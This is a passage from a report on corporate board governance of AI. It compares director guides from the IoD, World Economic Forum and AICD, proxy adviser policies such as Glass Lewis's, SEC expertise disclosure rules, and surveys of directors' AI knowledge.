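Some of the questions are poor choices for a board. Two concern whether the company's ethical principles and goals are machine-readable, so that engineers can build them into code. Few directors could tell whether a "yes" was correct. Turning a commitment to fairness into something a computer can follow is also a hard research problem, and a manager who claims to have solved it has probably misunderstood the question.

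The IoD is better on AI-generated errors in the papers that directors read. It warns directors to look out for confident claims with no source, sudden changes of tone within a report, and summaries that no one can trace to checked data. Any careful reader could apply this advice, even without technical knowledge. An appendix describes seven ways to use AI, each with an opportunity, a risk and a first step. For cyber defence, one of the first steps is to rehearse the board's response to a threat detected by an AI system.

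The Institute of Directors also wants the board to keep a final veto over introducing an AI system or continuing to use one. The review committee, with members from departments such as legal, IT and human resources, should be able to stop projects too. These powers are firmer than anything in the Australian guide. But using a veto takes more knowledge than asking a question, because a director who wants to stop a system that managers support will have to explain what is wrong with it.

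In a March 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders, the IoD found that limited expertise among managers and boards was one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI.

### The World Economic Forum's toolkit

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, released its AI toolkit four days before the 2020 meeting. *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020) credits more than 100 companies and technology experts, including people from IBM, the consultancy Accenture and the Spanish bank BBVA, who worked on it for a year. AICD also contributed, four years before it published its own guide.

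Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the Forum's work on AI, said that the project had found few boards that understood AI, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies* (2020). The Forum responded by dividing the subject of AI the way boards already divide their work.

The toolkit has 13 modules. Eight deal with strategy: brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, the operating model, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development. Four deal with control: audit, ethics, governance and risk. The last covers duties common to most of the others. (The Forum's launch announcement mentions only 12. The module on sustainable development was probably a late addition, since the toolkit's own introduction leaves it out of the count.)

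Directors can read the modules of the World Economic Forum's toolkit separately and concentrate on those that match their committees, so a member of the audit committee would start with the audit module. The Forum strongly recommends that every director read the ethics module, and advises them to read the whole toolkit. Letting directors choose modules is a sensible way to get busy people started, but it also makes it easy for them to read only about the parts of AI that resemble what they already know.

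The World Economic Forum worked out boards' responsibilities for AI by applying the *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance*, an international standard. Lawyers reviewed the results, and directors on several pilot boards tried them out. The Forum's *Operations Strategy* module keeps the usual division of work between management and the board.

### One module from start to finish

The *Governance* module of the World Economic Forum's toolkit begins with the board's responsibilities in six areas: which committee oversees AI, whether the company needs an ethics board, how it assesses risks, how it monitors compliance and responds to violations, how it trains people, and what it tells shareholders.

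A four-step exercise follows. First, the board goes through a long list of activities that may need oversight and removes any that don't apply. Second, it decides whether someone already oversees each remaining activity, and whether that person or committee is suitable. Third, it decides whether to set up an AI ethics board and whether to change its own committees. Fourth, it fills in a grid showing who does what, using seven letters: O for oversight, A for approve, D for decide, R for recommend, C for counsel, E for execute and I for informed.

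One activity on the list is deciding what level of performance is unacceptable in an AI system. For the bank's customer-service agent, the chief operating officer might recommend the error rate at which the bank would switch it off (R). The risk committee would approve the rate (A), the ethics board would give advice (C), and the head of customer service would switch the agent off if it reached that rate (E). Everyone would then know who was responsible for switching the agent off if it started giving customers wrong information.

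The module then helps a director get the subject onto the board's agenda. Before the first discussion, she should read about the issues, talk to the executives responsible for technology, operations, data and ethics, and find out which colleagues are keen, worried or uninterested. The first meeting would cover why AI needs oversight, where the company's existing programmes have gaps, and which principles to adopt. Later meetings could examine whether people make decisions about AI as the framework prescribes.

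This is the most methodical of the three guides. A board that completed the grid would have a clear record of who was responsible for what, but it could do so without any director learning how AI works. Someone has to choose the error rate, and the module doesn't teach directors how to tell a reasonable figure from a reckless one.

The World Economic Forum does bring up competence in the second step, where the board considers whether its committees can provide "independent, unbiased and well-informed oversight". If they can't, one option is to replace their members, which is blunter than NACD's advice on directors who do poorly in an evaluation.

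### A picture of AI from 2019

Most of the research for the toolkit was finished in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Its introduction gives examples of AI finding the fastest route, recommending films, predicting when machines will fail and recognising a melanoma from a photograph. The toolkit predicts that chatbots will get better at answering questions, but describes AI as a collection of systems for specific purposes. It describes general artificial intelligence as robots that think and act like people, and says this is "many years away".

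A director who relied on this picture today would be badly out of date. It would not prepare her for a single model that can draft a contract, write software and summarise her board papers, or for agents that act on a company's systems without waiting for instructions. AICD and the Human Technology Institute report that 32.5% of organisations in the Institute's late 2025 survey already had at least one use for agents.

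The introduction is also misleading in a less obvious way. In it, the World Economic Forum told directors that AI systems improve over time as they learn from their own decisions. Some do, but many get worse because the world changes and no longer matches the data developers trained them on. The Institute of Directors calls this "model drift" and tells boards to set up monitoring for it. The Forum knew about the problem, since its governance module includes regular tuning among the activities to oversee. But a director who read only the introduction might assume that a system that passed its tests at launch could only have improved since then.

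The exercises have aged much better than the description of the technology, because a company needs to know who can switch off a system whatever the system does. The governance module has an entry for AI that the central IT department doesn't run. This is close to what people now call shadow AI, where employees use tools such as ChatGPT at work without permission. A board could still use the grid if it added AI agents and wrote its own account of what AI can do.

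### What the Forum has published since

In January 2022 the World Economic Forum released a second toolkit, also titled *Empowering AI Leadership*, this time for executives. It aims to help them understand how AI affects their roles, ask the right questions and recognise the main trade-offs. The contributors included specialists from Deloitte and PwC who, according to the business school INSEAD, held that "a culture of large volume experimentation" helped distinguish market leaders. Like the first toolkit, this one came out before ChatGPT.

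More recently the Forum has turned to what AI can do for directors. In the article it published in September 2026, Jørgensen advises boards to revisit their skills matrices and succession plans and to build "sufficient AI literacy" to oversee the technology, but she doesn't say how much is sufficient.

She also expects boards to choose directors less for what they know and more for their judgement, curiosity and courage, because AI will make information available to everyone. This may be right about general business knowledge, but it is less convincing about knowledge of AI, since a director who asks an AI system whether the company's other AI systems are safe still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Jørgensen thinks easier access to information might open boards to people with less experience, or the higher expectations that come with it might put good candidates off.

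Boards can also borrow material from some governments. The reading list in the Forum's governance module includes a model framework that Singapore's data protection regulator proposed in 2019. The AICD and Human Technology Institute guide of 2024 recommended the Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment, which public bodies use to examine a system's likely effects. Both can help an organisation check its use of AI, rather than what its directors know.

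### How the guides compare

None of the three main guides includes a test of directors' knowledge. Of the programmes described so far, only NACD's certificate with Carnegie Mellon clearly ends in an exam. The lack of a test matters most for the Australian guide because it sets a minimum, which implies that some directors fall below it.

| Guide | Standard of knowledge | How directors learn | Test |
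|---|---|---|---|
| AICD and Human Technology Institute, 2026 | A "minimum viable understanding", with no list of required facts | Reading the guide, board training, outside experts; 16 questions and 16 red flags | None in the guide |
| Institute of Directors, 2025 | "Capability and confidence" to evaluate risks and opportunities | Working through about 80 questions under 12 principles | None; the board answers for itself |
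| World Economic Forum, 2020 | Enough for "well-informed oversight" by the relevant committee | Reading 13 modules, with exercises, agendas and further reading | None; the board may replace or educate committee members |
| Jørgensen, 2026 | "Sufficient AI literacy" to oversee AI | Left to the board, which should also revisit its skills matrix | None |

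## Do proxy advisers and investors require directors to understand AI?

NACD, AICD and the other publishers of guides do not penalize directors who ignore their advice. Shareholders can vote against those directors, though, and many consult a proxy adviser first. Glass Lewis, one of the two large advisers, has had a policy on AI since 2025. It asks companies to show that their directors know a lot about AI, but it recommends voting against directors only after poor oversight of AI has harmed shareholders.

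### How a recommendation puts pressure on a director

Shareholders of listed American companies elect directors at annual meetings, and most of them vote in advance, by proxy. A big pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every candidate, so it pays an adviser for research and recommendations. One adviser, Glass Lewis, reports in its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* that it covers more than 30,000 meetings a year and that its customers together manage over $40 trillion. Glass Lewis and its rival, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), control more than 90% of the market, according to a December 2025 White House executive order, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*.

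According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Glass Lewis 2025 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2024), some institutions always follow a proxy adviser's recommendations, some treat them as one factor, and others vote by their own policies.

Suppose Glass Lewis recommends voting against a director. Investors with 8% of the votes follow the recommendation automatically. Investors with another 30% take it into account, and half of those votes go against her, bringing the total to 23%. She still keeps her seat easily, because directors usually stand unopposed. But Glass Lewis expects a board to respond when more than 20% of votes go against a nominee, so her colleagues have to find out why investors objected and tell them what the board will do about it.

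Glass Lewis may also oppose a director at a third company if it has opposed her at two others within a year for identical reasons, according to the law firm Weil's summary, *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026).

Directors rarely lose their seats because a proxy adviser recommends voting against them. At many companies a director who loses the vote has to offer her resignation, but the board can refuse it. At others an unopposed candidate needs only a single vote to win. The pressure is mostly on a director's reputation, which matters a good deal to people who hope for more board seats.

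### What Glass Lewis asks for

Glass Lewis released its AI policy in November 2024, for shareholder meetings from January 1, 2025. The same few paragraphs apply to every company that develops AI or uses it in its operations, from frontier developers to companies that only use a chatbot.

Glass Lewis wants these companies to disclose clearly the board's role in overseeing AI, including how they ensure that directors are "fully versed on this rapidly evolving and dynamic issue". It suggests that boards fill gaps in their skills by educating directors, appointing people with AI expertise, or both. It also says companies should consider a strong internal framework that includes ethics. Glass Lewis lets companies decide whether the full board, a committee or particular directors should oversee AI.

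Glass Lewis probably doesn't mean "fully versed" literally. That would be a far higher standard than AICD's "minimum viable understanding", and few AI researchers could meet it, let alone part-time directors. Glass Lewis doesn't list anything a director should know, and it uses the same phrase in its cybersecurity policy, which, as Cooley points out, was the model for its AI policy. It also asks companies to disclose how they are educating directors, not to prove that the directors have learned anything, so a sentence in the proxy statement about an annual briefing might well be enough.

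Glass Lewis will generally not base a voting recommendation on a company's AI oversight or disclosure unless there has been a material incident. It looks more closely when there is evidence that insufficient oversight or management of AI has caused "material harm to shareholders", so harm to others counts only if shareholders are also harmed. It then examines which directors were responsible for AI and how the board responded. If it finds the oversight, response or disclosure inadequate, it may recommend voting against the "appropriate directors".

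### An insurer and a bank

If nothing has gone wrong, Glass Lewis would generally not oppose directors for ignoring nearly everything it asks for on AI. For example, a listed insurer might use AI to sort claims even though none of its ten directors could explain how the system works, the board has never had a briefing on it, and the proxy statement doesn't mention it.

Glass Lewis would treat the insurer more strictly for some lapses unrelated to AI, even if nobody had lost money. It would generally oppose the chair of the governance committee if the insurer belonged to the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest listed American companies, and failed to disclose the board's role in overseeing environmental and social issues. It would typically oppose the chair of the nominating committee if the insurer had four directors instead of ten.

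Suppose the bank with the customer-service agent lets the agent act on accounts. For three months, the agent refunds fees to the wrong customers, which costs the bank $400 million and lowers its share price by 10%. The board's technology committee had received one report on the agent and asked no questions about it.

Glass Lewis would ask whether the harm was material. Its guidelines give no threshold, but a $400 million loss would probably be material at most banks. It would then look for evidence that poor oversight or management caused the loss, and the unread report would be some evidence of that. It would identify the technology committee as responsible and review how the board responded and what it told shareholders. If dissatisfied, it could recommend voting against one or more members of the committee at the next annual meeting.

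The directors' knowledge of AI would matter only indirectly. Glass Lewis looks for the directors who were in charge of AI, so a former machine-learning engineer on the committee would be among those it was most likely to oppose, while a member of the pay committee who knew nothing about AI would probably be safe. This gives specialists a small reason to stay off the committee that most needs their expertise. If the committee had commissioned good tests, understood them and been unlucky, Glass Lewis might have no grounds to oppose anyone.

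Glass Lewis's policy is a little like a Caremark claim, since both usually apply after something has gone badly wrong. But Glass Lewis needs only to find the oversight insufficient, while shareholders who sue must prove bad faith. The penalty under the policy is also much smaller.

### Will the policy last?

The policy is still in force. The 2026 guidelines keep, unchanged, the sentence about "fully versed" directors that Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025* quotes from the first version. Glass Lewis's 2026 revisions concern matters such as mandatory arbitration, executive pay and shareholder rights, according to Bell, Gartland and Grasso, in *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. In August 2026 Weil still listed AI incidents among the reasons Glass Lewis might oppose an individual director.

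*Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard benchmark policy in 2027 and move clients to voting frameworks that reflect the clients' own priorities. Its research on each company will offer four perspectives instead of a single house view: management-aligned, governance fundamentals, active owner and sustainability (JD Supra, *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*).

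Breheny and colleagues expect votes to become harder to predict. After a loss like the bank's, Glass Lewis might well support the technology committee under its management-aligned perspective and oppose it under its active-owner perspective. A director could then reasonably conclude that only some of Glass Lewis's clients had seen a recommendation against her. In September 2026, Glass Lewis also merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

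Proxy advisers are also under political pressure. The executive order accuses ISS and Glass Lewis of using their power to advance "radical politically-motivated agendas", by which it means mainly diversity and environmental policies, and gives several agencies work to do:

- The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must review all its rules and guidance on proxy advisers, enforce the anti-fraud laws against misstatements in their recommendations, and assess whether they should register as investment advisers.
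- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission must investigate whether they compete unfairly or mislead consumers.
- The Secretary of Labor must take steps to revise the rules on people who advise pension plans on voting.

The Justice Department has separately withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take antitrust action against ISS, as Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports.

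The order doesn't mention AI, and the Glass Lewis policy on AI is fairly safe from its main complaint. The White House thinks investors' returns should be the only priority, and Glass Lewis opposes directors over AI only when shareholders have lost out. A policy of opposing directors merely for knowing nothing about AI would be harder to defend, because Glass Lewis would have to argue, before any loss had occurred, that ignorance threatens returns. Glass Lewis is unlikely to adopt such a policy while several agencies are investigating it.

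### ISS

Cooley says ISS recommendations affect voting results more than Glass Lewis's do at most companies. ISS does not appear to have an equivalent policy on directors' knowledge of AI. According to *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes* (Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, 2026), its main changes for 2026 concern capital structures, boards' responsiveness, pay and its approach to environmental and social proposals.

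ISS could still oppose directors after an AI disaster, because it has a general policy of doing so for serious failures of risk oversight. That wouldn't help an investor worried about a board that doesn't understand AI but has so far avoided such a failure.

ISS did at least ask about AI in its survey ahead of the 2026 season. Among investors, 58% thought it was timely for companies working with AI to use a global framework, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But 84% of non-investors thought it was too early, according to Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season*. If companies object to adopting a published framework, they would probably object more to an adviser grading their directors.

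### What investors say they want

The largest fund managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, publish voting guidelines of their own and don't have to follow either adviser. The best evidence of what investors in general want from boards on AI is in Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*. Wenger, an analyst at Glass Lewis, reports answers from American investors to the firm's policy surveys of 2024 and 2025:

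- 67% judge AI issues case by case, and 29% have no benchmark or voting policy on them;
- 65% think every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI governance and ethics;
- 49% think the company should write the board's oversight of AI into a committee charter or similar document;
- 46% think the full board or one of its committees should have the job of overseeing AI.

The last figure is surprisingly low, given that 65% want to read about the board's oversight of AI. Perhaps some respondents wanted to leave the choice to companies, as Glass Lewis does. Wenger doesn't say how many investors answered, so a few large funds could have changed these percentages a lot.

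These answers are all about structure and disclosure. An investor who wants a committee's charter to mention AI may assume that the committee will include people who understand it, but hasn't asked for that. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees its deployment, and report its material effects on operations and consumers. Wenger mentions no recommendation to disclose what directors know about AI.

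### What large companies disclose

Wenger also reviewed the proxy statements published in 2025 by companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Of these companies, 54% disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Of those, 63% gave the job to a committee, most often audit or technology, and 37% to the full board. Across the S&P 100, 45% had an AI policy or clearly described the principles governing their use of AI, but only 28% had both a policy and board oversight. By subtraction, about 29% disclosed neither.

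That is a poor result for companies of this size, whose lawyers had known of Glass Lewis's policy for months, but one would expect it from a policy that doesn't penalize companies for disclosing nothing. Some boards that disclosed nothing may still oversee AI well, and a company can truthfully state that its audit committee oversees AI even if nobody on the committee could explain what an AI model is.

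Wenger gives no figure for how many of the hundred have directors with AI skills, but she compares three companies in detail.

| | Meta | Citigroup | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | Technology Committee | Full board, with parts assigned to three committees |
| Identifies directors with AI expertise | No | No | Yes |
| Describes AI education for directors | No | Yes | Yes |

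Meta is the only one of the three that trains general-purpose AI models for the public, and it told shareholders the least about what its directors know about AI. Wenger says some investors may find its disclosure insufficient given how much AI it uses. Under Glass Lewis's policy, though, this disclosure would not have been a reason to oppose any of Meta's directors.

She also notes that Lockheed received no shareholder proposals on AI in 2025, and suggests that its thorough disclosure may have discouraged them. Another possible explanation is that campaigners are more interested in a social network that children use than in a defence contractor.

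### Votes on AI proposals

A shareholder with as little as $2,000 of shares in an American company can put a proposal about its approach to AI on the ballot without waiting for an incident. Most such proposals are only requests, so the board can decline them even if they pass.

Of the 29 shareholder proposals on technology in the 2025 proxy season, nine dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, compared with nine of 36 the year before. Shareholders at Meta asked for reports on subjects ranging from oversight of the data used in AI to the risk of deepfakes in online child exploitation. Their proposals were about what Meta's products might do, not whether its directors understood them.

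Glass Lewis judges shareholder proposals on AI case by case. According to the shareholder proposals volume of its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, it considers what the proposal asks for, how the company's disclosure compares with that of its peers, and any lawsuits, fines or controversies. A proposal that a company appoint an AI expert to its board would probably struggle to win its support, because Glass Lewis thinks choosing directors is generally a matter for the nominating committee.

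Wenger reports that several of the AI proposals at Meta won high support from shareholders unaffiliated with the company, but Meta's dual-class shares obscured that support. Such shares give some holders, typically founders, far more votes per share than others. If a founder controls 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that half of the other votes support, the official result is only 20% support. The same founder can re-elect the whole board even if every other shareholder objects. At a developer with this structure, a Glass Lewis recommendation against a director could embarrass her but could not remove her. A developer that hasn't listed its shares has no public vote.

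Average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds was 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026). Shareholders also had fewer proposals to vote on, and the Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that filings on human capital, environmental and social topics fell by more than 30%. Support may therefore have risen only because weaker proposals disappeared. Neither figure is specific to AI proposals.

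Shareholders may soon lose this option. The executive order directed the SEC's chairman to consider revising or rescinding the commission's rules on shareholder proposals, including Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying proposals on the ballot. On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, saying that the rule exceeds the commission's authority and intrudes on state law. Whether shareholders could make proposals would then depend on state law and each company's governing documents. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, was still urging Congress on December 1 to oppose the change.

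### Two attempts to regulate expertise

American regulators have twice considered making companies disclose whether their directors have a particular kind of expertise. They adopted the requirement for accounting but dropped it for cybersecurity.

The accounting rule followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the SEC to make companies disclose whether their audit committee includes at least one financial expert. A company may go without one but must explain why. Under the SEC's definition, the expert must understand accounting principles and controls, and must also have experience preparing, auditing or analysing accounts, or actively supervising people who do.

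The SEC widened the definition in its first draft after companies complained that too few people would qualify, so a former chief executive who actively supervised a finance director can count. The rules also state that naming someone as the expert does not increase that person's legal liability, which removes one reason to refuse the title.

In March 2022 the SEC proposed something similar for cybersecurity. Companies would have had to name any director with expertise in the subject and describe it. The SEC suggested evidence to consider, such as work experience, degrees and certificates, but did not define expertise. It dropped the requirement from the final rules of July 2023 because it accepted that directors with broad skills in strategy and risk management can often oversee cybersecurity without being specialists. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what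 expertise their managers have, but investors may not learn what expertise the directors have.

| | What companies must disclose about directors | Official definition of an expert | Will Glass Lewis oppose directors before anything goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Whether the audit committee has a financial expert, and if not, why not | Yes | Yes, if the audit committee lacks financial expertise |
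| Cybersecurity | How the board oversees the risk | No | Generally not |
| AI | No specific rule | No | Generally not |

The last column of the table probably depends on the one before it. Glass Lewis can fault an audit committee for lacking financial expertise because that expertise has a published definition. To do the same for AI expertise, it would first have to decide whether a former software executive, a professor of statistics, or someone with the Carnegie Mellon certificate qualifies.

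The SEC's reason for dropping the cybersecurity proposal also applies to most companies that only buy AI, such as the bank. It is weaker for a frontier developer, whose managers want to release a product and so have some incentive to read test results generously. Audit committees face much the same problem with company accounts, and Congress decided that investors should know whether any committee member was a financial expert.

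## How much do boards say they know about AI?

Proxy statements often name the committee that oversees AI but seldom describe what its members understand. Most of the evidence on directors' knowledge therefore comes from surveys, which accounting firms, insurance brokers and directors' associations run every year or so. The results depend heavily on which question is asked, because a director who says her board knows little about AI may still say the board can oversee it.

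### Deloitte's two surveys

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has put the most direct question to boards. Between May and July 2024 it surveyed 468 people in 57 countries, 86% of them directors and the rest senior executives. According to Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, the question was "How much does your board know about AI and how it works?" The answers were:

- highly knowledgeable and experienced: 2%;
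- moderate knowledge and experience: 19%;
- limited: 41%;
- minimal: 30%;
- none: 8%.

The last three figures add up to 79%, the total Deloitte publicised. The 2% at the top is about nine people, and four times as many said their boards knew nothing about AI.

AI was not yet on the board's agenda for 45% of respondents, and only 14% said their boards discussed it at every meeting. The first figure may slightly overstate how many boards neglect AI. Chikatomo Hodo, a director of several large Japanese companies, told Deloitte that boards often cover AI as part of a wider discussion of digital transformation.

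Deloitte repeated the survey in January and February 2025 with 695 respondents in 56 countries. In the second edition of its *Governance of AI*, 66% reported "limited to no knowledge or experience". About a third of boards therefore had at least moderate knowledge, up from about a fifth the year before. The share of respondents whose boards did not have AI on the agenda fell to 31%.

A drop of 13 percentage points in about eight months is fast, though the second group was half as large again as the first and did not necessarily come from the same boards. (Some commentators credit the 66% to the consultancy McKinsey, but the wording and the accompanying figure on agendas match Deloitte's.)

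Deloitte does not appear to have published a third wave. Its later board surveys, such as those behind *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI* and *Board governance in 2026*, are about overseeing the workforce and setting the agenda. The best-known figure on directors' knowledge of AI is therefore nearly two years old.

### Little expertise, but enough to oversee AI?

Very few boards claim expertise in AI. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) reports a survey of more than 200 directors of US public companies, conducted with the Diligent Institute in autumn 2025. Only 8% said their boards had strong AI expertise, the lowest figure for any subject in the survey. When asked to pick up to three subjects they found hardest to oversee, 40% chose technological developments, including AI. This was the most common choice, ahead of innovation and intellectual property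 at 27%.

Asked to choose up to two changes that would most improve their board's oversight of risk, 47% of these directors chose more frequent and structured discussions by the full board, while 19% chose more education on emerging risks. More discussion would help a board that understands AI but never makes time to discuss it, but a board that doesn't understand AI could learn very little even from monthly discussions.

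The insurance broker WTW instead asked directors, officers and risk managers around the world how far they agreed that their fellow directors had "the necessary skills and knowledge" to oversee each of 12 subjects. Many of the respondents were at private or fairly small companies. In the resulting *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2025* (2025), 48% agreed for AI, compared with 84% for financial performance and 63% for cybersecurity. AI came last, just behind climate risk. Respondents also ranked AI last of the 12 for its importance to the business, so many of them may not have seen the lack of knowledge as a problem.

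More respondents were confident in the next survey, which had 975 respondents in 2026. Willis, the WTW business that runs the survey, reports in *Geopolitical and AI-related risks among top concerns for directors and officers worldwide* (2026) that 55% believed their board members had the skills and knowledge to oversee the implementation of AI. Ruiz (2026) still concludes in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026* that many boards lack AI skills, which is fair because 45% of respondents did not say that theirs had them.

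Two thirds of Deloitte's respondents thought their boards knew little about AI, while more than half of WTW's thought theirs could oversee it. These findings seem to conflict partly because WTW surveyed different people more than a year later. But someone could also hold both views. A bank director might think that a board with long experience of risk can oversee an AI customer-service agent without knowing much about how it works. The SEC accepted a similar argument about cybersecurity in 2023. The director might also be overestimating her colleagues' ability to oversee AI.

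BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) found that 75% of board members rated their AI knowledge as level with or ahead of their peers', but chief executives did not fully agree.

Two other surveys from autumn 2026 are less specific about knowledge. Compliance Week's *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (2026) reports that keeping pace with AI is a top challenge for boards. The accounting firm BDO runs this survey every year, and the previous edition covered more than 200 directors of US public companies (BDO, 2025). Directors who already know a good deal about AI can still worry about keeping pace, so the finding doesn't show how many boards know little.

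The other survey, by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, was about audit committees. Cohn (2026), in *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*, reports that these committees are overseeing AI more, but that their members' readiness to do so is still developing. That is a little worrying, because Wenger found in her review of proxy statements that the audit committee is one of the two committees to which large American companies most often delegate AI oversight.

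### How boards are trying to learn

Deloitte also asked in both surveys what boards were doing to learn about AI. Respondents could give several answers.

| What the board is doing | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors are improving their knowledge independently | 57% | 59% |
| The board receives foundational education | 40% | 48% |
| External specialists come in regularly to discuss AI | 37% | 36% |
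| The board is adding AI specialists as directors | 8% | 10% |

Only foundational education grew much, and about half of boards still had none. Independent study was the most common method in both years. It probably leaves the widest gaps in knowledge between directors, because the keen ones read a lot and nobody checks whether the others do.

Daniela Weber-Rey, a company director, told Deloitte that directors could once learn about a company's operations by walking round its factories. She thought that even a high-level understanding of generative AI requires classroom training. She added that the French and German corporate governance codes recommend that directors educate themselves, and that companies there have to help them.

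In the United States, NACD's figures suggest that few boards plan their education on AI. EqualAI reported that 18% of respondents to NACD's 2025 survey had an AI education plan, far below the 48% in Deloitte's survey that provided some education. The difference could arise because many boards hold a briefing on AI without deciding what should come next. Other accounts of NACD's results report that 17% had a plan and 6% had a committee dedicated to AI.

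A board may sensibly give AI to an existing committee, so the low figure for committees isn't necessarily bad news. The lack of education plans is harder to excuse. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 38% of directors named deploying AI across the business among their company's top priorities for 2026, about twice the share of NACD's respondents with an education plan. Some companies are therefore probably committing to AI before their boards have planned how directors will learn about it.

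Directors can also learn about AI by using it. Corporate Board Member cites separate research with Diligent in which 66% of directors said they used AI for board work, such as preparing for meetings, but only 22% had any process for governing that use. Formal policies of the kind Justice Lee suggested in *Bekier* are evidently not yet common among US boards.

Most respondents to a Deloitte survey were unsure whether their directors used AI tools. The survey, published in a July 2026 issue of Deloitte's *Board Practices Quarterly*, drew on responses from 92 public and 14 private companies. Nearly half of the public companies had not formally made any AI tools available for board work. The search firm Korn Ferry told Corporate Board Member that most directors have no access to their company's secure AI system. One S&P 500 company had switched off the AI features in the software that delivers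 its board papers.

This caution protects confidential papers, but it also gives directors fewer chances to learn about AI by using it. A director who has seen an AI system make a mistake in summarising a document she knows well has learned something useful that a slide presentation might not convey. If a board has no approved tool, its directors can learn this only by using private ones.

In the full results of the same survey, Deloitte reports that companies improve boards' AI capability through management briefings and director education more often than through recruitment or board evaluations. Briefings are convenient, but they risk creating the "circular governance" that NACD warned about in its guide.

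### PwC on skills and recruitment

The most recent large survey with a question on boards' AI skills is the *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) by PwC, another accounting and consulting firm. It was published in September and covers about 600 directors of US public companies. PwC asked directors to choose up to three skills that the board as a whole needed to strengthen to improve its oversight. Seventy-one percent chose AI. No other skill got even half as many votes, according to PwC's *Governing what’s next* (2026).

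Directors broadly agree that their boards need stronger AI skills, but a board that already understands AI fairly well might still want to improve. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* describes the 71% as the share of directors for whom AI is the capability "most in need of strengthening". This slightly overstates the result, because some of those directors may have considered one of their other choices more urgent.

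Directors put much less weight on specialist knowledge than on cultural fit when they choose new colleagues, which PwC calls a disconnect. In the same survey, 81% rated alignment with the board's culture and ways of working as very important in a candidate, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise in subjects such as AI, cybersecurity or sustainability.

A more charitable explanation is that a board can train its existing members if it wants them all to know more about AI, and NACD advises boards not to rely on a single expert. A director who can't work with her colleagues may also have little influence, whatever she knows. But "culture" can easily mean not asking awkward questions, and a board that needs to challenge management on AI would be wrong to recruit for that.

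PwC's figures on succession suggest that the charitable explanation is incomplete. 55% of directors thought that at least one colleague should be replaced. Of those, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, but only 36% said that their boards were taking skill gaps into account in succession planning. So even when a director thinks that a colleague should be replaced, the board usually isn't choosing new members to fill the gaps it knows about.

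Board assessments may not help much either. In a PwC survey, 73% of directors said their board's assessments could be improved, and 49% said they were not candid enough. NACD's approach depends on these assessments to find directors who don't understand technology.

The year before, PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) found that 55% of directors also wanted at least one colleague replaced, but only 21% of those directors cited a lack of expertise. The share of all directors citing it therefore rose from about 12% to about 21% a year later. PwC did not ask what kind of expertise was missing, so the increase may partly reflect other subjects, but the result on AI skills makes AI an obvious candidate.

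The 2025 edition has no figure comparable to the 71%. PwC asked which skills boards planned to add over the next 12 months, and the top three were industry knowledge (34%), finance (27%) and operations (22%). Only 35% of directors said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight. Boards have not been recruiting mainly for AI, although Korn Ferry told Corporate Board Member that many now want candidates who have led a company through a change of technology. Such a person would know how AI projects go wrong in a business, which is useful at a bank, but might never have built or tested a model.

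### The main results together

The Human Technology Institute's survey of Australian leaders, mentioned earlier, belongs in the table because it bears on whether people expect the board to be in charge of AI, though it does not measure knowledge of AI.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | May–July 2024 | 468 directors and executives, 57 countries | How much does your board know about AI? | 79% limited, minimal or no knowledge; 2% high |
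| Deloitte | January–February 2025 | 695 directors and executives, 56 countries | How much does your board know about AI? | 66% limited to no knowledge |
| WTW | Published 2025 | Directors, officers and risk managers worldwide | Do your fellow directors have the skills and knowledge to oversee AI? | 48% agree |
| NACD | 2025 | US directors | Does your board have an AI education plan? | 18% do |
| Corporate Board Member and Diligent | Autumn 2025 | More than 200 US public company directors | In which subjects does your board have strong expertise? | 8% report it in AI |
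| Human Technology Institute | Late 2025 | 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers | Who is primarily responsible for safe and lawful AI? | 21.8% name the board; 52.9% the chief executive |
| Willis | Published June 2026 | 975 senior decision-makers worldwide | Do board members have the skills and knowledge to oversee AI? | 55% believe so |
| PwC | Published September 2026 | 594 US public company directors | Which skills must your board strengthen? (up to three) | 71% choose AI |
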